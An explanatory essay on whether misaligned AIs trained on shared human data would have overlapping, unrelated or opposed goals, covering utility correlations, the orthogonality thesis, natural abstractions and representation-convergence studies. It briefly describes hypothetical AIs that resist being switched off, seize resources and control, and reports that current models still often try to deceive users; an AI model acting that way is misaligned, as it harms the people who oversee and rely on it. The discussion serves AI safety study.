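# Whether AIs trained on the same human data would share goals, ignore each other's goals or clash over them

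## What does it mean for two AIs' goals to overlap, to be unrelated or to clash?

Large AI models from different developers learn from much the same human-made text and images, most of them gathered from the internet. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict this material piece by piece. In *post-training*, the developer uses examples and rewards to shape the model's behaviour, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The resulting model can have goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, and researchers call such a model *misaligned*. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* that much of the earlier work on misalignment looks at a single AI. But several developers might each end up with a misaligned AI, and then it matters how those AIs' goals relate to each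 other. The AIs might want the same things or unrelated things, or one might want exactly what another wants to prevent.

### The usual picture

The usual answer is that two AIs' goals would be unrelated. The stock examples come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. If the paperclip maker and the pi calculator shared a world, neither would have a stake in whether the other succeeded. They would compete only for matter and energy, because paperclips and computers both use them up.

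The rivalry follows from a claim that Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and getting resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* gives the example of Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges. Peelie has reason to acquire money for oranges and knives, to talk people out of switching it off, and to take control of its building. Its goal has nothing to do with people, but pursuing that goal brings it into conflict with them. A second robot that cared only about lemons would come into conflict with Peelie in the same way.

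All of these AIs are hypothetical, and their inventors chose the goals partly for being strange. These examples show how AIs with unrelated goals would behave, but they give no reason to expect that AIs trained on the same human data would have unrelated goals.

### Concepts, goals and utility functions

A *concept* is a category or quantity that a mind or model uses to sort and predict things, such as "tree", "pain" or "fairness". A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that encodes a concept or a particular input in a model. A *goal* is something a system's behaviour steers towards for its own sake, not just something the system knows about. Saying that an AI "wants" something means only that the thing is one of its goals in this sense.

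An AI can, at least in principle, understand a concept without having any goal based on it. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a very capable AI that wants only tiny titanium cubes. Such an AI could predict which jokes people will find funny and get full marks in a written ethics exam, but it would choose whichever action yields the most cubes. So two AIs could share every human concept and still have no goal in common.

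To compare goals with any precision one needs a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes that summarises what an agent prefers. The numbers are arbitrary in two respects, much as temperatures are: one may add a constant to all of them, or multiply all of them by a positive number, and the preferences stay the same. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, build their measure of agreement on this fact. They first shift and rescale each agent's utilities to a standard form, and only then compare them. Without that step, an agent that scores outcomes from 0 to 1,000 would look very different from one that ranks the same outcomes identically on a scale from 0 to 1. (Utility functions are an idealisation. Whether a present-day model's choices are consistent enough for one to describe them is something researchers have to measure.)

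### The orthogonality thesis and what it leaves open

People who expect AIs to have unrelated goals often appeal to the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a mind, whether dull or brilliant, could in principle have almost any final goal.

The second half of the thesis is a claim about possibility. It rules out the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must come to value kindness or truth simply by understanding them. The first half can easily be read as a statistical claim that goals and intelligence vary independently, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on the thesis, moves from the statistical reading to the claim about possibility within a few lines. It explains "orthogonal" as varying independently,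 "to some extent", asks whether intelligence and motivation are unrelated, and then quotes Bostrom's statement about what could be combined in principle.

Bostrom's arguments support reading the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which goals are possible. He notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give an AI an arbitrary goal. He also says that a paperclip-like goal would be easier to build than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, made before large language models existed. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise says that the thesis does not cover which goals are easy or hard to produce, and that any method of growing AIs will favour some preferences over others. It argues that gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance, favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. As the book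 says, this is a separate argument from the thesis.

On either reading, the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to goals, not how one mind's goals relate to another's. Suppose every developer ended up building a paperclip maker, at every level of intelligence. Knowing how intelligent a system was would not help you predict its goal, since every system would have the same one. Other combinations of intelligence and goal would still be possible. The thesis would therefore hold in both senses even though all the AIs shared a goal.

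The claim that two AIs' goals would be unrelated therefore needs its own assumption about where goals come from. Some of Bostrom's points support the opposite assumption. He describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so that even two people who seem like opposites to us are close together in it. He also lists "inheritance" among the ways to predict an AI's motivation. A machine made by copying a human brain in detail might keep the original's motivations, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them. A language model has a much looser connection to human minds, because it learns from what people have written and drawn, and it is hard to say from first principles how much of anyone's motivation it picks up that way.

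### A measure of agreement

A standard statistical quantity, the Pearson correlation, gives "overlapping", "unrelated" and "opposed" an exact sense. Take two utility functions U and V over the same list of outcomes, and subtract from each its own mean, so that positive numbers stand for better than average and negative numbers for worse. Multiply the two results outcome by outcome and add up the products. Then divide by a factor that cancels the scales:

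r = Σ(Uᵢ − Ū)(Vᵢ − V̄) / √[ Σ(Uᵢ − Ū)² × Σ(Vᵢ − V̄)² ]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two functions express identical preferences and −1 when they express exactly opposite ones. Near 0, a high score from one agent does not, on average, predict a high or low score from the other.

Four outcomes can illustrate this: a world with many happy people, a world with many unhappy people, a world turned entirely into paperclips, and nothing at all. Suppose AI A favours the world of happy people, abhors the world of unhappy people, and is indifferent between paperclips and nothing.

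| | Many happy people | Many unhappy people | All paperclips | Nothing | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse of A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Paperclip maker | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Variant of A | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |

Every row already has a mean of zero, so we can multiply the scores directly. For A and the paperclip maker, the products are −3, 3, 0 and 0, which sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. This is because the paperclip maker scores happy and unhappy people alike, and that is the only distinction A makes. For A and its variant, the products are 6, 6, 0 and 0, which sum to 12. Dividing by the scale factor, the square root of 18 × 10 (about 13.4), gives a correlation of 0.89. The variant slightly favors paperclips and A doesn't, but the two would make the same choice in most situations.

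If each row is treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per outcome, the correlation between two rows is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Unrelated goals are at right angles, which is why some authors call them "orthogonal". In the orthogonality thesis, the word instead describes the relation between intelligence and goals.

Researchers who train AI systems use the same measure. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares reward functions, the scoring rules that a system learns to maximise in reinforcement learning. It removes differences that could never change which behaviour is best, takes the correlation r of what remains, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − r)/2). Identical preferences are at distance 0, unrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1. *STARC* (2023), a later and more general framework, rewrites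 this distance as half the gap between two functions after normalising each to the same length. Sourbut and colleagues similarly define their measure as one minus half the gap between the normalised utilities. They leave open how to measure the gap, but with ordinary straight-line length their measure carries the same information as the distance.

### The answer depends on which outcomes count

The correlation between two agents' preferences depends on which outcomes are included, and leaving some out can change it completely. A and the paperclip maker have a correlation of 0 over the four outcomes in the table. If only "many happy people" and "all paperclips" are within reach, A prefers the first and the paperclip maker the second, so their correlation is −1. If the only reachable outcomes are "many unhappy people" and "all paperclips", both prefer the paperclips, and the correlation is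 1. With just two outcomes, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless an agent is indifferent between them. The zero in the table averages over situations in which the two would be enemies and situations in which they would be allies.

Neither AI values a world full of unhappy people, so neither would try to bring one about. Removing that outcome and keeping the other three lowers the correlation from 0 to −0.5. More generally, goals that are unrelated across all conceivable outcomes are usually opposed across the ones that someone might pursue.

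Edouard Harris and a co-author posting as simonsdsuo got a similar result from learning agents in a series of simulations that includes *Instrumental convergence* (2022). Two agents moved about a grid of nine squares, each with its own reward for every joint position. One agent, standing in for a human, learned its best behaviour while the other moved at random. The second, standing in for a powerful AI, then learned its best behaviour against the first one's, which was now fixed. The researchers worked out how useful each position was to each agent across many possible rewards. When the rewards were unrelated, with a correlation of 0, the usefulness of positions had a correlation of about −0.5, so where one agent was well placed, the other tended to be badly placed. This happened even though the agents could not block each other's way. The opposition disappeared only when the rewards had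 a correlation of about 0.2. That threshold depends on a toy world and on one particular way of mixing shared and independent rewards, so it will not carry over to real systems. Still, the direction of the effect suggests that mild agreement may be too little to prevent conflict.

Gleave and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which two goals look more alike than they are. A user ranks three places, and a system learns the ranking with the second and third swapped. While the first place is reachable, the system goes there and its behaviour looks perfect. If the first place becomes unreachable, the system goes to the one the user likes least. They advise measuring agreement over a broad range of plausible events, including some that cannot happen in the training environment but might happen later. Sourbut and colleagues go further and give some weight to every outcome, arguing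 that what agents can bring about does not change how far their preferences agree. That seems right as an account of what two AIs want, but predicting whether they will fight also requires considering which outcomes are feasible.

Kierans and colleagues assess each "problem area" separately before giving an overall verdict. Their score for an area is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals there, so the same two agents can be allies in one area and opponents in another. With four mutually exclusive goals spread evenly over a large population, the score is 0.75. They also make the simplifying assumption that an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody there. This fits the usual picture badly, because Peelie has no goal concerning people, and people would still have reason to worry about Peelie.

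### Random goals as a baseline

To model unrelated goals, suppose that each of two AIs gets a random utility for each of n outcomes, independently of the other AI and of the other outcomes. The correlation between their utilities then averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). The products summed to calculate the correlation are each as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel, and they cancel more thoroughly when there are more outcomes.

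With four outcomes, the correlation between two random sets of utilities typically deviates from zero by 0.58. If the utilities follow a bell curve, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and about one random pair in twenty has a correlation of 0.89 or more. With 500 outcomes, the typical deviation shrinks to 0.045, and about 95% of random pairs have correlations between −0.09 and 0.09. A correlation of 0.3 between two real models over 500 outcomes would be more than six typical deviations from zero, so chance would be a very poor explanation for it.

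However, real outcomes are seldom independent. An AI that values human happiness will give similar scores to fifty slightly different happy futures, so the fifty count for little more than one. If a list of 500 outcomes contains only about 20 that differ in ways the AIs care about, the typical deviation goes back up to 0.23, and a correlation of 0.3 is not unusual.

The assumption that two AIs' utilities are random may fail if both were trained on the same human data. Suppose a fraction f of the variation in each AI's utilities comes from a component they both took from that data, and the rest is random as before. The expected correlation between their utilities is then f, so if the fraction is a third, the correlation should be about 0.33. Similar post-training at different companies would add to the shared component, and differences in their methods would add to the random one.

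But this model assumes that the shared data shapes the AIs' utilities, when it might give them only shared knowledge, as with the maker of titanium cubes. It also assumes that both AIs take up the common component with the same sign. If one of them reverses it, so that whatever the data marks as good counts as bad, the expected correlation is −f. A common source is a reason to expect related goals, but it doesn't by itself determine whether they overlap or clash.

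### Four ways for two goals to be related

Two AIs may want the same outcome. For example, both may want there to be more happy people and be equally satisfied whoever brings them about. Such a goal is *impersonal*. A and its variant are an example, and their correlation is high.

Two AIs may instead care about the same thing in opposite directions, like A and its reverse. A and its reverse have more in common than A has with the paperclip maker, because they attend to the same difference between outcomes and give it the same weight. They also share concepts, since an AI with no concept of happiness or suffering could hardly aim to produce or prevent either.

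Two AIs may also want the same thing, each for itself. Goals such as "my reward" or "people under my care" are *self-regarding*, meaning that they refer to their holder. Two AIs can have such a goal in identical words and disagree about nearly everything that matters to them. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. Each car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, less 3 if both take the motorway and less 2 if both take the beach road. The cars are built to the same specification, yet their utilities correlate at only about 0.15 over the four possible combinations. Over the two combinations in which they take different roads, the correlation is −1, because whichever car takes the motorway gets 6 points and the other gets 2. Each car's best outcome is worth 6 points, but the highest average the two can reach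 is 4. Whether self-regarding AIs would fight or bargain over such a gap depends on how much they would lose by fighting.

Finally, the two AIs may want different things, as in the usual picture. The correlation between their preferences is then near zero over a long list of outcomes, but it is likely to be negative over the feasible ones wherever both AIs need the same resources.

Agreement, opposition and rivalry over a single object all presuppose that separately built AIs have the concept of that object in common.

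## Why would separately built AIs learn the same concepts?

Separately built AIs may learn the same concepts because some ways of summarising the world work far better than others, so any capable learner would end up with them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A rival explanation is that the AIs share concepts because they are similar to each other, for example in the data they learn from. Both explanations predict that today's models will have many concepts in common. They differ on whether AIs would still share concepts if their designs and training grew apart, and on how reliably they would share concepts like "good" and "harm", which an AI might base a goal on.

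### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most of a thing's detail and keeps what helps predict its effects elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Chaos is part of the reason. When balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so those are the only facts a distant observer can use. The second, convergence, is that a wide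 variety of learners will find and use roughly the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might allow many compact summaries, and different learners might settle on different ones. Or AIs might converge on summaries that people do not use, so that two AIs could have goals about the same thing when no human has a word for it. How two AIs' goals relate depends mainly on convergence, while human-compatibility affects whether people could understand what the AIs agreed or disagreed about.

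Wentworth regards the hypothesis as empirical. He proposed simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information survives at a distance, and checking whether that information is compact and whether people would recognise it. The next step would be to train learners in the simulated world and look inside them for the same information. In 2021 he wrote that the tools for this did not yet exist, and much of his later work has been mathematical.

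### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same world. Each model contains *latents*, which are variables that the agent cannot observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

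- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer in any one region measures the temperature of the whole gas, and once that temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region reveal practically nothing about the motions in another.

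For a more exact example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but nobody knows this, and every bias from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Before the first flip, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely for the second batch. If the first batch has 700 heads, an observer should expect about 700 in the second, give or take 20 or so. The batches therefore carry information about each other. But an observer who already knows the bias is 70% will expect 700 heads in the second batch, give or take about 14, whatever happened in the first. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds approximately, because either batch reveals the bias to within a percentage point or two.

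The coin's bias contains what the two batches of flips have in common and nothing else. Other summaries fail one of the conditions. We can usually tell from either batch whether the coin lands mostly heads, but that summary leaves out too much. Among coins that land mostly heads, one that gave 900 heads in the first batch will probably give more in the second than one that gave 600. A complete list of the first 1,000 flips contains everything we could learn from the first batch about the second, but nobody could reconstruct that list from the second batch.

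Now suppose Alice's latent is the bias. Bob may use any latent that also makes the two batches independent. His latent must contain everything the batches have in common, or some connection between them would remain unexplained. Since either batch reveals the bias, the bias is one of the things they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. Bob might think in odds of 7 to 3 and also keep track of the coin's weight, but one could still work out Alice's 70% from his latent. If Bob's latent is natural as well, one can also work out his latent from Alice's, so the two are the same concept in different notation.

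Wentworth and Lorell also show that only a natural latent would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could legitimately use the full record of either the first batch or the second as his latent, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. The paper's worked example uses the cruder summary, whether a batch came up mostly heads. Knowing the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with 1 bit without that knowledge. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

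The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts and divide the world into parts in the same way. It is also weaker than Wentworth's claim of convergence. Natural latents do not exist for every pair of observations, a translation may exist but be very long, and the theorem does not show that Bob will think in Alice's terms. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that he will. They argue that a system that can pass on a limited amount of information will tend to keep the smallest summary that still connects its observations, and that a natural latent, where one exists, is that summary.

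Language models fit the assumption of equal predictions fairly well, since they are all trained to predict the same sort of text. But the theorem guarantees matching concepts only for material on which the models' predictions agree. Two AIs acting in the world could meet situations unlike anything in that text, where their concepts might no longer match.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

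*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts but explains it differently. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move fast through water, although their ancestors looked nothing alike. The resemblance also depends on both having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same sea but have a completely different shape. On this view, learners with similar data, pressures and architectures will converge on similar concepts, but may diverge if any of those change.

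According to the essay, even aliens should have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of an object, because they face the same physics and have limited computing power. Aliens who lived at our scale would probably also have concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. But only aliens that had studied Earth or trained on human data would be expected to have concepts of chairs, money and promises. Language models have trained on human data, so they should have all of these concepts.

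An earlier essay, *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), argues that learners also need similar goals to learn the same concepts. It describes a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a player flips one square at a time. Suppose one system scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will benefit from having the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical system that scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle will do better with "edge" and "middle". If goals shape concepts like this, AIs that start with the same concepts but acquire different goals might later develop different concepts.

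In reply, one reader suggested putting both systems on the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, which it can't do well without learning the other's concepts. AIs that deal with people or with one another are in much the same position.

The natural abstraction hypothesis and the convergent hypothesis both predict that similar language models will have similar concepts, so finding that they do doesn't favour either one. The same is true of most evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks are converging on a common way of representing the world. To distinguish between the natural and convergent hypotheses, researchers would have to keep the world the same and change the learners, for example by replacing a camera with sonar, using a very different architecture, or rewarding different things. If the concepts still matched, that would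 favour the natural hypothesis, but if they matched less as the learners became less alike, that would favour the convergent one.

A defender of natural abstractions, replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, largely accepts this test and says that a failure to converge under different pressures and goals would be among the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. But the defender adds that the systems must have fairly general abilities. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once their science was good enough. Differences in senses should therefore matter less as learners become more capable. The convergent hypothesis doesn't imply this, since strong optimisation may cause concepts that agreed on ordinary cases to diverge. However, the requirement of general ability also lets a defender explain away almost any failure to converge by saying that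 the systems weren't capable enough. For the test to be fair, the defender would have to say in advance how capable the systems must be.

### Are "good", "harm" and "fairness" natural?

Temperature and the angle of a gear are easy cases because they don't depend on who observes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that he would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of the electron inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts related to acting, and least on those he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. His example is "easy to understand". What counts as easy depends on the mind, and an AI to which nothing feels like an effort might classify things quite differently. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.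 Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AIs' concepts will be alien where it matters.

A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws a milder conclusion from evolutionary psychology. Human moral instincts look like adaptations to life as intelligent primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures would share ideas like "good", and other species with a similar social life might too, but intelligent descendants of ants might not.

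"Harm" may depend less on human social life than "fairness" does. Damage to a person, a dog or a tree can show in several ways at once, such as how it moves, grows and survives, so even an observer with no stake in any of them would find it useful to have one concept for that damage. Fairness requires several parties, something to divide and a standard for dividing it, and people use different standards, such as equal shares, need or work. "Good" covers harm, fairness and much else, so it is the least likely of the three to have one compact summary.

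For an AI that learns from human text, though, people are part of the environment. Suppose two neighbours each write about a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit. If either account alone shows that people there consider this unfair, and if that fact explains everything the two accounts have in common, then "unfair by local standards" meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Real accounts would have more in common, so the fit is only approximate. A species without landlords or tenants would have no use for the concept, but two AIs trained on such accounts would both benefit from it, even if Yudkowsky is right that it depends on human minds.

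### Using a word and having the concept

According to one argument, language models must learn moral concepts in order to predict people, whose actions and writing depend partly on their values. In a text, a woman might return a wallet she found, a jury might award damages, or a boy might complain that his sister got the larger slice. To predict how such texts continue without memorising all of them, a model needs something equivalent to the concepts "honest", "harm" and "fair". A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* extends this argument to values that people profess but do not live by, because people use those values to describe and explain themselves. The reader compares this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. The reader also points out that an AI can predict people's values in this way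 without sharing them.

The AI safety researcher davidad makes a much bolder claim in *Dialogue* (2026), a published exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He also thinks models become strategically capable most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. His renewed confidence comes largely from conversations with the models. He grants that they still often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. That comparison makes his view hard to test, because almost any bad behaviour could count as such a mistake.

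Gabriel, the other participant, thinks that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. He argues that human morality works fairly well close to ordinary experience but fails badly outside it, and that models give contradictory answers to moral questions when the wording changes. The more general objection is that a model can learn exactly how people use a word without having a concept that carries over to new situations.

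Many different rules can fit everything people have said about what is fair. Suppose we describe every situation with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone got hurt and whether they had agreed to the risk. That makes 1,024 possible situations. If people have called 1,000 of them fair or unfair, and a model has learned all those verdicts, it could still classify each of the remaining 24 either way, so 2²⁴ different rules, nearly 17 million, fit human usage perfectly. The rule the model learns depends on the biases of its architecture and training, which make some rules easier to learn than others. Two models with similar biases may well learn the same rule and so agree about fairness in new situations, but people might judge those situations differently.

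People may not have a settled rule for new situations either. When davidad and Gabriel discuss choosing embryos for their genes, davidad approves of enlarging the human gene pool if nobody is coerced, but condemns shrinking it. Gabriel thinks coercion matters more, and objects that whether a gene pool has grown or shrunk depends almost entirely on how you measure it. They disagree even though both have presumably used the word "good" all their lives without much trouble. Where human judgement is this unsettled, two AIs can't learn a single answer from human text, and they would agree only if something else about their training led them to the same one.

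### Overlapping data and copied outputs

Two models can learn the same concepts from different documents. The two batches of coin flips had no flip in common, but both revealed the bias. Similarly, if one developer trained a model on half the pages on the web and another developer trained one on the other half, both models would probably learn "money", "promise" and "unfair", because each half would contain many examples of all three.

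Direct overlap in training data matters more for concepts that appear in few documents, such as the technical terms of a small research field or the moral vocabulary of a small community. If only one model was trained on those documents, the other may lack the concept. The mix of sources also matters, since a model trained mainly on English text and one trained mainly on Chinese text might both learn "fairness" but apply it to different situations. Developers rarely publish complete lists of their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how much of it overlaps.

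Two models trained on overlapping data also share the gaps in that data. If hardly anyone has written about how to treat ten copies of one digital mind fairly, the shared data won't lead the two models to the same answer. They might still reach the same answer because their architectures and training methods are similar.

Training on another model's outputs can fill such gaps. Developers sometimes do this deliberately to pass on a stronger model's abilities, but it can also happen by accident because the web now contains a lot of model-written text. In the example with 1,024 situations, the second model might see the first model's verdicts on some of the 24 that people never judged. Each new verdict halves the number of rules that still fit, so 20 verdicts would reduce it from nearly 17 million to 16. The second model would then nearly copy the first one's rule, including any quirks. How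 far real models behave like this has to be tested, and a reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes doing so by training one learner on another's outputs and checking whether the two generalise in similar ways.

Copying of this kind makes separately built AIs more likely to share concepts, including ones that people don't share. If several misaligned AIs had learned the same slightly inhuman version of "harm" from a common teacher, any goals they based on it would concern the same thing. But their agreement would add little evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis beyond what the teacher alone provides, because they would not have arrived at the concept independently.

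## How far do trained models' internal representations agree?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different tasks, or from different kinds of input such as images and text. Much of the current debate about whether AI models share concepts goes back to this claim. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and according to the hypothesis, a good enough learner can infer what that world is like from either.

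Huh and colleagues' claim is close to Wentworth's claim that different learners find the same summaries, but they tested theirs on existing networks. They compared representations, so their results don't by themselves show that the networks share concepts.

### Counting shared neighbours

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. We can compare two models by looking at which inputs each one places close together. Comparing their coordinates one by one wouldn't work, because the 37th number in one model has no particular counterpart in the other.

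The main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model received the images and a language model received the captions. Take one item, such as a photo of a lighthouse. Find the ten images that the vision model places nearest to it, and then the ten captions that the language model places nearest to the lighthouse's caption. If three items appear on both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all n items:

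overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists of item i's k nearest neighbours in models A and B. A network processes its input in successive layers, each with its own representation, so the researchers compared many pairs of layers and kept the best score.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the best-matched models shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average. For two unrelated models and a single pair of layers, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which here is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Chance would therefore give 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten, so 1.6 is far too many for a coincidence. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

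Part of the gap comes from the captions, which leave out most of what a photo contains. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the match improved. Text can also express abstract ideas that are hard to photograph, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they accept that the hypothesis needs refining to cover such cases. Fairness and harm are also abstract, so comparing images with text can reveal little about them.

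A model's training objective also affects how closely its representations match those of other models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. It was not trained with the usual objective of predicting the next word. A large language model's low score may therefore reflect its training to predict the next word more than any lack of knowledge about the world.

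Agreement is easier between two language models, since they can receive exactly the same input. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the upward trend continues with newer language models, as long as the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between vision and language models stays well below agreement between models of the same kind. So 0.16 probably understates how much two chatbots have in common, though some of their agreement will come from similar training data and design.

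The score also depends on how many items the researchers use. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to match vision models more closely. The lighthouse's nearest neighbours in a small collection might be other towers and coastlines, but in a collection of a million they might all be lighthouses. To match fully, the two models would then have to place the same ten lighthouses closest to it.

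Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this drop to the change of scale. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but only the nearest 0.001% of a million. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in the settings they tested. Both results fit the idea that models share broad groupings more reliably than fine distinctions. Two models could have much the same concept of a lighthouse or a promise but differ in which lighthouses or promises they represent as most alike.

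### Correcting for chance

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a global measure. Unlike counting neighbours, it takes into account inputs that lie far apart as well as those close together. It uses a table for each model of how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs, and measures how closely the two tables match, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can inflate similarity scores such as CKA. If a model represents each input with several thousand numbers and the test has only about a thousand inputs, CKA can be well above zero even for two unrelated models. Comparing every pair of layers and keeping only the highest score inflates the result further. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 pairs, while two with 80 layers each have 6,400. Larger models tend to use more numbers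 per input and have more layers, so their raw scores can rise even if they are no more alike.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each image went with a random caption. They recalculated the score, again keeping the best pair of layers, and repeated this many times. They then took as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

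calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. In an invented example, a CKA score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 falls to 0.17, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, and that there is little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

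Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest on shuffled data, which need not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose one pair of layers has a real score of 0.50 and a chance score of 0.10, and another has a real score of 0.45 and a chance score of 0.40. Calibrating the highest real score against the highest chance score gives 0.17, while calibrating the first pair on its own gives 0.44. If larger models have more pairs like the second, their calibrated scores will fall even when their real match is improving.

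In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without looking at how well the models matched. When they chose a layer in advance, either the middle one or the last, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. So Gröger and colleagues were right that the raw CKA scores were poor evidence of global convergence, but their correction doesn't show that global convergence is absent.

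### Agreeing on who is near whom, but not on how near

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) see a different problem with the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close, while CKA depends on how close they are.

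To separate these, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they connected all the inputs in a network with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many direct links two models' networks shared. After calibration, this overlap generally rose with the models' capability, as neighbour overlap did. But when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

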